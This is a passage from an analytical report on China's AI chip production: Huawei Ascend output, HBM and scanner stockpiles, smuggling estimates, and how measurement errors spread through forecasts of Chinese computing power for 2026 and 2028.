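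The Information also reported that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM, and has told some that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. The report relies on anonymous sources and gives no volumes. But a company with a large stock of HBM would be unlikely to ask customers to find their own, and the tenfold price rise also suggests a shortage.

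An analyst can include smuggling in the test by subtracting it from monthly use along with domestic production. This requires knowing where the memory came from, which is getting harder. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei now ships its own HBM without naming the manufacturer, and that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet. An analyst who mistakes smuggled stacks for domestic ones will count supply as secure when a stricter cut-off could stop it.

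### The "three-year" stock of scanners

In September 2026, several news sites reported that Chinese memory makers had three years' worth of ASML machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) credits the claim to a Financial Times article by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu, who relied on people familiar with the matter. The clearest version is on the Russian site iXBT, where *Китайские производители памяти CXMT и YMTC закупили у ASML литографы* (Dexter, 2026) reports that CXMT and YMTC bought enough DUV scanners for about three years of *expansion*.

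That covers only machines for new production lines at two memory companies. It leaves out SMIC, which makes the logic dies, and the parts that keep existing lines running, so it is much narrower than a three-year buffer of tools and parts for the Chinese chip industry. If foreign supply stopped, CXMT could keep adding capacity until about 2029 only if its older scanners still worked.

Adding capacity may also take a modest number of scanners. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to add about 85,000 wafers a month of capacity during 2026. If each wafer needs 15 immersion passes and each scanner makes 1.33 million passes a year, CXMT would need 11 or 12 more scanners. Three years of expansion at that pace would take about 35, or a tenth of the immersion scanners China has reportedly acquired.

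China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). This is consistent with a stockpile, since buyers who have already stocked up order less, but the share would also fall if ASML's sales elsewhere grew.

CXMT also needs tools other than scanners. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis finding that the company probably has enough equipment for HBM production through 2026 or 2027, after which it would struggle to increase output. If both estimates are right, CXMT's scanners would outlast its other HBM tools, and the shorter period is the one that matters for accelerators.

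Nobody appears to have published a figure for stockpiles of spare parts. When Washington tightened its controls in December 2024, Chinese companies said they had stockpiled critical components but gave no quantities, according to Tom's Hardware. This is a serious gap, because how long the existing scanners last could depend on parts. Analysts at Bernstein warned that the MATCH Act, the proposed American ban on selling and servicing immersion scanners, could cap China's advanced capacity at current levels, Tom's Hardware reports. That assumes the installed machines keep working, and without parts, capacity would fall.

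### Huawei after 2020

Huawei's loss of TSMC in September 2020 is the closest thing to a real test of a supply cut-off. Wallstreetcn's *华为AI芯片来时的路* summarises an admiring book about the company's AI chips, published in August 2026. By this account, American rules stopped both development and shipments of two of Huawei's best products, the Kirin 9000 phone processor and the Kunpeng 920 server processor. The claim about shipments is exaggerated, since Huawei was still selling a laptop with a TSMC-made Kirin from 2020 more than three years later. A company can make its chip stock last a long time by using it only in products that sell in small numbers.

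He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, spent almost half her time in 2021 and 2022 on the domestic supply chain, including yields, packaging, testing and foundry processes like SMIC's. Some Chinese partners hesitated because they feared being sanctioned. On August 29, 2023, after a gap of almost three years, Huawei began selling a phone with a new Kirin processor made by SMIC.

Five years after the cut-off, Huawei still could not match the manufacturing it had lost. TSMC had made the Kirin 9000 on a 5 nm process, but Huawei's 2023 chip was made at 7 nm, and even the Kirin 9030 of late 2025 uses a process well short of 5 nm. Huawei's revenue also fell 29% in 2021, to 637 billion yuan, according to its annual report, though part of the fall came from the sale of its Honor phone brand.

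Within weeks of the 2023 phone's release, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) argued in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that American sanctions had failed. Two years later, the SemiAnalysis study of Ascend production concluded that the controls had limited how many chips China could make. The phone proved that SMIC could make a 7 nm chip, while the later study counted accelerators, so the controls could have failed to prevent SMIC from making the chip and still limited how many chips China produced.

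Three years is probably too optimistic for a country that lost all foreign supply at once, because during those years Huawei bought phone processors from Qualcomm and SMIC could still buy foreign machines, parts and materials. But Chinese suppliers are much stronger now than they were in 2020, and some chipmakers prepared early. CSIS cites a Nikkei Asia report that by May 2021 the memory maker YMTC had had more than 800 staff working full-time for two years to remove American suppliers.

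### Substitution and invention

A test that holds domestic production fixed can be far too pessimistic because it ignores how people respond to a cut-off. Engineers redesign products, suppliers improve and governments spend more.

The best evidence for this objection is the 2025 forecast by Patel and colleagues, who expected Chinese HBM to be enough for at most 300,000 of Huawei's 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make 990,000 accelerators with Chinese memory. About three-quarters of these are 950PRs, which use a slower memory that Patel and colleagues had dismissed.

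The forecast did not include the substitute for HBM, but it has held up well on the HBM shortage. Epoch AI expects 240,000 950DTs to contain Chinese HBM. Together they have a bandwidth of 960,000 TB per second, the same as 300,000 910Cs.

Invention has also helped manufacturing. Huawei filed patents on self-aligned quadruple patterning, a way to print fine lines without EUV. Fortune (2026) considered it unclear whether this unusual route would reach the cutting edge. SMIC has since apparently used the technique for the finest wires in the Kirin 9030.

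But progress is slowest in lithography, where it would help most. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC, CXMT and YMTC have replaced foreign tools for etching, deposition, measurement and polishing, while lithography remains the main hurdle. This is great progress under the average, but it changes little under the weakest-layer method until a domestic scanner works at scale.

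The test can allow for growth in domestic production. Suppose that each month after the cut-off, the country in the example raises its production of every input by enough to make 2,000 more accelerators. Over two years it would make 1.55 million accelerators instead of 950,000, and output in the final month would be 58,000 instead of 10,000. A test that assumes constant production is therefore much too pessimistic if the country can improve that fast, but doing so would mean increasing its production of scanner parts almost sixfold in two years. Even then, it would make 850,000 fewer accelerators than normal.

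Substitutes also perform worse, like the 950PR's slower memory, or cost more, like multi-patterning. According to a study covered by TrendForce, China could make enough chips on older scanners, despite the cost, to narrow its gap in computing power with the United States. A country can recover some of the lost output by spending more, so output and cost have to be measured together.

Prices already reflect part of that cost. Huawei's indicated price for the 950DT rose above 250,000 yuan ($37,255) following the HBM shortage, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed about $20,000, at which the 950DT offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000. At the new price it offers only about half as much, and Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per dollar grows from 3.4 times to 6.3 times. The comparison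 is rough because Huawei's price is for a complete card. It also includes Huawei's profit, so a shortage can raise the price even if the accelerator costs no more to build. At the smugglers' price of $4,000 a stack, though, four stacks of HBM would cost $16,000, or 43% of the card's price.

To measure the production lost to a cut-off, an analyst has to compare output with what the country would have made without it. CSIS reports that China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8% in 2022, but the broad American export controls began only in October of that year, so they can't explain most of the fall. Weak demand for phones and computers would have reduced chip production that year even without any controls.

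## How do measurement errors affect forecasts of computing power?

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000. Estimates can differ this much because forecasters multiply and compare many uncertain measurements and don't always count the same thing.

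### From parts to computing power

For one type of accelerator, the forecast has two steps:

accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of (good logic dies ÷ dies per accelerator, good memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator, packaging slots)

computing power = accelerators × H100-equivalents per accelerator

Packaging slots are the number of packages that the packaging lines can attempt. Because the first step takes the smallest number, an error in the count of a plentiful part doesn't change the forecast. Patel and colleagues thought that China's advanced factories could make logic dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, but that Chinese memory would be enough for 300,000 at most. Their forecast would have been the same even if their logic die figure had been wrong by a factor of ten, but any error in the memory figure would have carried over in full.

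The second step depends on how the forecaster compares accelerators. Epoch AI divides an accelerator's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a peak of 1,000 trillion, so it counts as 0.51 of an H100. The older 910C has no native support for the 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the 910C's 16-bit peak as 752 trillion. The H100's is 989 trillion, so the 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100.

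On this scale, the old accelerator counts as 1.5 of its replacement. But if a customer runs an 8-bit model and the 910C has to process it at its 16-bit speed, the 910C counts as only 0.38 of an H100.

Results also depend on the unit used to measure computing power. An Nvidia B300 does 6.75 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as an Ascend 950DT but has only twice the memory bandwidth. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2028 output to be about 1% of Nvidia's in arithmetic and 3.2% in bandwidth. The unit also affects growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of the group's research, reports that the world's 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. The second figure uses a newer measure that includes memory and communication between chips.

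### How errors combine

Suppose a forecast multiplies four numbers: the memory wafers a factory starts, the share of the resulting memory that works, the share that goes to Huawei, and the computing power Huawei gets from each unit of memory. Suppose also that the analyst knows each number to within a factor of 1.5, so the true value is probably between two-thirds of the estimate and 1.5 times the estimate.

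If all four errors point the same way, the product is wrong by 1.5⁴, or about 5 times. If the errors are independent, some of them usually cancel. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and independent errors add up as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(4 × (ln 1.5)²) = 0.81, and e^0.81 = 2.25

An estimate of 900,000 H100-equivalents would then have a range of 400,000 to 2 million if the errors are independent, and 180,000 to 4.6 million if they move together.

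Forecasts of Chinese output probably fall somewhere in between. Epoch AI takes its wafer numbers for the memory maker CXMT from SemiAnalysis, so an error there appears in both groups' forecasts. A single event can also affect several inputs. Stricter enforcement of export controls, for example, would reduce smuggling and make it harder for CXMT to buy tools and improve its yields.

A forecast that takes the smallest of several estimates tends to be too high, even when each estimate is fair. Suppose the median estimates for logic dies, memory and packaging are each enough for one million accelerators, and the errors are independent. The forecast is then one million, but the chance that all three supplies reach that level is only one in eight. If each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of the true value, the median output is about 820,000. If the factor is 2, it is about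 710,000.

The bias disappears if one input is much scarcer than the others, which is why it hardly affected the 2026 forecast by Patel and colleagues. It would matter much more in a year when memory and logic dies were about equally scarce.

Adding medians has a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Estimates of this kind are usually lopsided, since actual output could be a third of the estimate or three times it, but never below zero. For four equal and independent sources, each known to within a factor of 2, the median of the total is about 7% higher than the sum of their medians.

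### Epoch AI's 1.5 million Ascends

Epoch AI builds its 2026 estimate from four sources of memory. The table applies its conversion rule to each.

| Accelerator | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents each | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 0.76 | 327,000 |
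| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | | about 870,000 |

The total is within about 1% of the 880,000 that Epoch AI publishes. Accelerators with Chinese memory make up 66% of the units but only 58% of the computing power, because the 910Cs that use up the stock of foreign memory are more powerful. As far as anybody has shown, China could have made none of the accelerators without foreign scanners, because SMIC and CXMT both print with ASML machines.

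The four figures have very different origins. The 750,000 is Huawei's reported production target, which Epoch AI takes from Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI notes that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but this is weak confirmation because half of the total is Huawei's own target.

The 430,000 includes about 280,000 accelerators that could be built with HBM left over from the stockpile. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 166 million GB at 16 GB each. Huawei used 122 million GB in production from late 2024 to the end of 2025, including memory in packages that failed. The remaining 45 million GB would fill 350,000 910Cs, of which 80%, or about 280,000, would work.

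Subtraction makes errors much larger in relative terms. If the stockpile is 10% smaller than estimated, the leftover falls from 280,000 accelerators to 176,000, a drop of 37%. If 75% of packages work instead of 80%, the leftover falls to 215,000.

The other 150,000 of the 430,000 come from an estimate of smuggling that Epoch AI calls "highly speculative". Epoch AI treats unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, as sales of smuggled HBM, and converts the money into memory at $15 per GB. A Shenzhen broker recently quoted about $4,000 for a unit of HBM3E, which is roughly $167 per GB if the unit is a 24 GB stack. At that price, the revenue that Epoch AI converts into 80,000 accelerators for 2026 would buy enough memory for only about 7,000. Distributors probably charge less than the final broker, so the true number is probably between 7,000 and 80,000.

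Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents, and at no more than 6% at the extremes of its confidence intervals. The upper figure is only about 1.6 times the central one. An analyst combining four independent factors would have to know each to within a factor of 1.25 to get a range that narrow. Given how Epoch AI estimated the smuggling and the 950PRs, the interval looks too narrow, particularly on the low side.

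Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told journalists on September 17, 2026 that the supply of 950PRs on the market was "not very big" and that large-scale supply of systems built on the 950DT would begin at the end of the year or early in 2027. LiveNews.co.nz published Huawei's summary of the meeting as *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). If Huawei finished half the targeted 950PRs by December and no 950DTs, its 2026 output would be about 805,000 accelerators, or 520,000 H100-equivalents, 40% below the estimate.

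This may be too pessimistic, because accelerators are made before the systems that contain them ship. The same summary mentions a cluster of 256,000 accelerator cards that Huawei is now installing and testing. If those are all 950DTs and Huawei has already made them, they account for four-fifths of Epoch AI's 320,000.

The time a chip spends in the factory may explain part of the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. At that pace, only wafers started by the end of April could become accelerators in 2026. Epoch AI allows five months for memory wafers.

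Revenue provides a rough check on the unit estimates without relying on factory data. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected its AI processors to bring in about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing these amounts by Epoch AI's unit figures gives $8,000 per accelerator in 2026 and $9,400 in 2025. Blablová and Rahman put the price of the 910B, a weaker product, at about $16,000. Huawei may give large discounts, or use many accelerators in its own data centres without recording a sale. If not, the unit estimates are too high for both years.

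### Grunewald's forecast and the missing H200s

The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast the computing power that China would acquire from all sources in 2026. His central estimate was 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be Nvidia H200s that China imported legally, and about 25% would be Ascends made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Ascends whose dies Huawei had obtained abroad through intermediaries.

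A B300 does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so the total is roughly 810,000 H100-equivalents. The interval spans about a factor of 2 in each direction, as it would if the total were the product of three independent factors, each known to within a factor of 1.5.

Multiplying Grunewald's 60% import share by the total of 320,000 does not necessarily give a likely number of imports. Suppose that China is certain to get 100 units from other sources, and that a trade deal has a 60% chance of bringing in another 250 and otherwise brings in none. The median total is 350. Imports make up 71% of the total if the deal succeeds and none of it otherwise, so their average share is 43%. Multiplying 43% by 350 gives 150 imported units, but China would import either 250 or none. Legal imports of H200s depended on such a deal, so Grunewald's shares can be reasonable averages even if multiplying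 them by the total does not give likely quantities.

As a rough guide, 60% would be 192,000 B300-equivalents, or about 485,000 H200s, since the H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100. Far fewer arrived. Tom's Hardware reported in spring that Nvidia had licences and orders but had not delivered any. Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing had told them to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

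In August, Stan (2026) reported the first shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. Sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue that quarter (凤凰网, *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each, although American licences allowed up to 100,000 per company. In the next quarter, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, then stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia has left China out of its data-centre forecast for the current quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026).

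The two quarters total less than $3.3 billion. Assuming an H200 costs $25,000, that would buy at most 132,000 of them, equivalent to about 52,000 B300s. This is roughly a quarter of the number implied by Grunewald's share.

His interval still contains the total when the figures are revised. With 52,000 in place of 192,000, the total drops to 180,000. If Epoch AI's higher estimate for Huawei also replaces his figure for Ascends, the total rises to about 450,000, which is still inside the range. (This sum may count some Ascends twice, because Epoch AI includes those with foreign dies.) A forecast of the total can therefore be right even if its breakdown is badly wrong. That may not matter to somebody who wants to know how much computing power Chinese companies have, but measuring independence requires an accurate breakdown, because H200s count as foreign and Ascends as domestic.

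Grunewald's 25% figure for Ascends made in China comes to about 200,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's figure for Huawei is 880,000. Most of the difference probably comes from the 950PR, which needs no HBM, and from 910Cs with foreign memory.

### The record of past forecasts

| Forecast | What it predicted | Later estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | At most 200,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 (Epoch AI) | At least 4 times too low |
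| Blablová and Rahman, July 2025 | Huawei might miss its target of 400,000 in 2025 | 800,000 (Epoch AI) | At least 2 times too low |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 Ascends in 2025 | 800,000 (Epoch AI) | Under 1% |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs with Chinese HBM in 2026 | 240,000 950DTs, plus 750,000 950PRs without HBM (Epoch AI) | Close on HBM, but missed the 950PR |
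| Grunewald, for 2026 | About 190,000 B300-equivalents of legal H200s, as implied by his share | At most about 52,000, from Nvidia's sales | Nearly 4 times too high |

Only the last row compares a forecast with company accounts. The other rows compare one estimate with a later one, because Huawei doesn't publish its output. The close match between 805,000 and 800,000 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for several inputs. Blablová and Rahman were also writing for Epoch AI, so its figure for 2025 at least doubled in about a year.

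Some errors come from confusing stocks with production capacity. Huawei was drawing on its foreign stocks in 2025, so Kessler's figure of 200,000 could have been a fair estimate of what China could make by itself but far too low for what Huawei would assemble. His short statement did not make clear which he meant.

The opposite mistake is to assume that production from stockpiled parts can continue at the same rate. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 forum post, calculated that Huawei had enough imported parts for 1.1 million 910Cs. The figure is plausible, since 2.9 million dies at two per accelerator and a 75% packaging yield give 1.09 million. But Huawei could use those parts only once. Anyone who took the figure for annual capacity would have wrongly expected another 1.1 million the following year.

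Confusing dies with chips can distort a forecast just as much. In their SemiAnalysis study, Patel and colleagues first say they expect Huawei to be able to make "millions of chips" in 2025. They later say they expect SMIC to make the dies for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs that year, which is about 2.5 million dies because each 910C has two. There was only enough memory for 805,000 accelerators. All three figures are defensible for the same year, but the largest is about three times the smallest.

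Even a correct statement about growth can mislead without a starting point. In September 2025, RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* reported a doubling. Doubling Kessler's figure would give 400,000, while doubling Epoch AI's would give 1.6 million.

Peak speed is also easy to mistake for delivered performance. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek concluded that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, below the 76% implied by peak speed. At 60%, the 430,000 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would equal 258,000 H100s instead of 327,000.

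Blablová and Rahman used the same test to estimate how much of the 910C's peak speed users actually get. They multiplied the H100's peak, 989 trillion operations a second, by 60% and got 593 trillion, or about 80% of the 910C's own peak. But they also mention tests in which the H100 reached only 700–750 trillion. If DeepSeek compared the two chips' measured speeds, the 910C delivered only 420–450 trillion, less than 60% of its peak. The same test result can therefore make Huawei's hardware and software look efficient or wasteful, depending on which H100 figure is used.

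The errors in the last two rows of the table have a different cause. Huawei designed an accelerator around the shortage, and two governments stopped most of a trade that had looked likely. More accurate measurements of factories would not have prevented either error. Forecasters can only allow for such errors by using separate scenarios, such as one with imports and one without.

### What to measure first for 2026

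A simple way to rank the measurements is to change one at a time by a plausible amount and see how much the total changes. The table starts from the 870,000 H100-equivalents calculated above.

| Uncertain quantity | Plausible change | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR output | Half the target | −22% |
| Foreign HBM left for 2026 | Stockpile 10% smaller, nothing smuggled in 2025 | −22% |
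| 910C conversion rate | 8-bit work at 16-bit speed | −19% |
| 950DTs finished by December | None | −19% |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | None | −5% |

The number of 950PRs should be checked first, because they make up half of the units and their count rests on a single reported target. The count also affects the estimate of independence, since halving it would lower the share of units with Chinese memory from 66% to 55%. Data on deliveries to the big buyers would resolve most of the uncertainty. Huawei announced in September that it had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems, called supernodes, to more than 370 customers, but AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) notes that the company did not specify how many chips a supernode contains. If each had 384, like Huawei's CloudMatrix system, the total would be more than 384,000 accelerators, but some supernodes may be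 far smaller.

The next unknown is how much foreign HBM was left over. Stocks are hard to see directly, but 910Cs use foreign HBM and 950PRs don't, so the mix of accelerators that customers receive would roughly show the amount. Date codes on the first 950DTs would show how many of them Huawei finished in 2026. Running the same AI models on a 910C, a 950PR and an H100 would be enough to measure the conversion rate, and any large Chinese buyer with all three could do it in a few days.

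Analysts can check forecasts of total computing power against large data centres, whose capacity they can estimate from the buildings, the power supply and the type of chip without knowing any factory's yield. Epoch AI calculated in November that Huawei's Ascend data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Such estimates include chips that use foreign memory, so they can't test a forecast of independence.

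All the changes in the table reduce the total, as would most of the likely errors. If all these changes happened together, Huawei's output would be about 260,000 H100-equivalents, 70% below the estimate. An error that large would be serious for anyone planning to train models on Ascends, but Huawei is far behind Nvidia at either figure.

### 2028 and the faster roadmap

The ranking changes for 2028, partly because the foreign stock will be gone. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two factors, the amount of usable HBM and the computing power each company gets from a gigabyte of it.

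| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's lead in computing power per GB | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Lead in total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

On a logarithmic scale, memory supply accounts for about four-fifths of the gap in 2026 and half of it in 2028. Epoch AI describes this as a shift in the constraint from memory to chip performance, but in its model HBM still determines how many accelerators Huawei can make in 2028. The uncertainty also grows by 2028. At the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, the gap could be little more than 20 times, so the range around the median is as much as a factor of 5.

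In 2025 Huawei promised to release a new Ascend chip every year and double the computing power each time. In September 2026 it accelerated that roadmap and split the next generation, the 960, into two versions. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) reports that the 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of the original target. The 960PR should follow in the third quarter. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted it cannot make enough accelerators to meet demand, and that some of the new figures are not yet supported by a datasheet.

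The earlier launch of Huawei's Ascend 960 would halve Nvidia's lead per chip in 2027. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's Rubin, at 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, to be 17.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* lists the 960 at 4 quadrillion, which would make Rubin less than nine times as fast.

If HBM is the limit, a better accelerator can reduce the number of H100-equivalents that a country makes. The 960 in Forrester's list has 288 GB of memory, three times as much as the smaller 950DT, but only twice the computing power. The memory for 300 of the 950DTs is enough for only 100 of the 960s, so total computing power falls by a third. The 960DT may also rely largely on Korean HBM, as The Information reported.

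A launch date is also a poor guide to volume. The 950PR was due in the first quarter of 2026, and Xu still described its supply as small in September. If the 960DT follows the same pattern, large quantities would not arrive before late 2027.

The most useful thing to know about 2028 is therefore how much memory Huawei will put in each accelerator, and of what kind. If it gave the 960 half as much HBM, it could make twice as many from the same supply, as long as it had enough logic dies. If the 960PR uses slower non-HBM memory, as the 950PR does, 750,000 of them would add about 760,000 H100-equivalents to Epoch AI's projection of just under 1 million. Benchmarks would be needed to measure how much performance accelerators with less or slower memory lose in real use. Outsiders will probably learn which memory Huawei chose only when the datasheets appear.

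CXMT's yield of finished stacks and the number of wafers it gives to HBM come second. A yield of 70% in 2028 would mean twice as many accelerators as a yield of 35%.

SMIC's yield on large dies comes third, though it hardly matters in 2026. It could matter more later, because accelerators with less memory each would need more logic dies in total, and Huawei's roadmap depends on larger dies or more dies per package. Errors in estimated yield grow quickly with die size. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of 137 mm² phone dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. If the phone yield were really 80%, the large-die yield would be 27%, which would more than double the forecast for a large accelerator.

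Forecasts of Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's depend even more on Nvidia's chip design than on SMIC's yield. Epoch AI assumes that the Rubin Ultra, Nvidia's main accelerator for 2028, will have 256 GB of memory, but reports have ranged from 192 GB to 1 TB. If HBM supply limits Nvidia too, a 1 TB version would cut the number it can make to about a quarter, and Huawei's share would rise from 1% to about 4% with no change in Chinese production.
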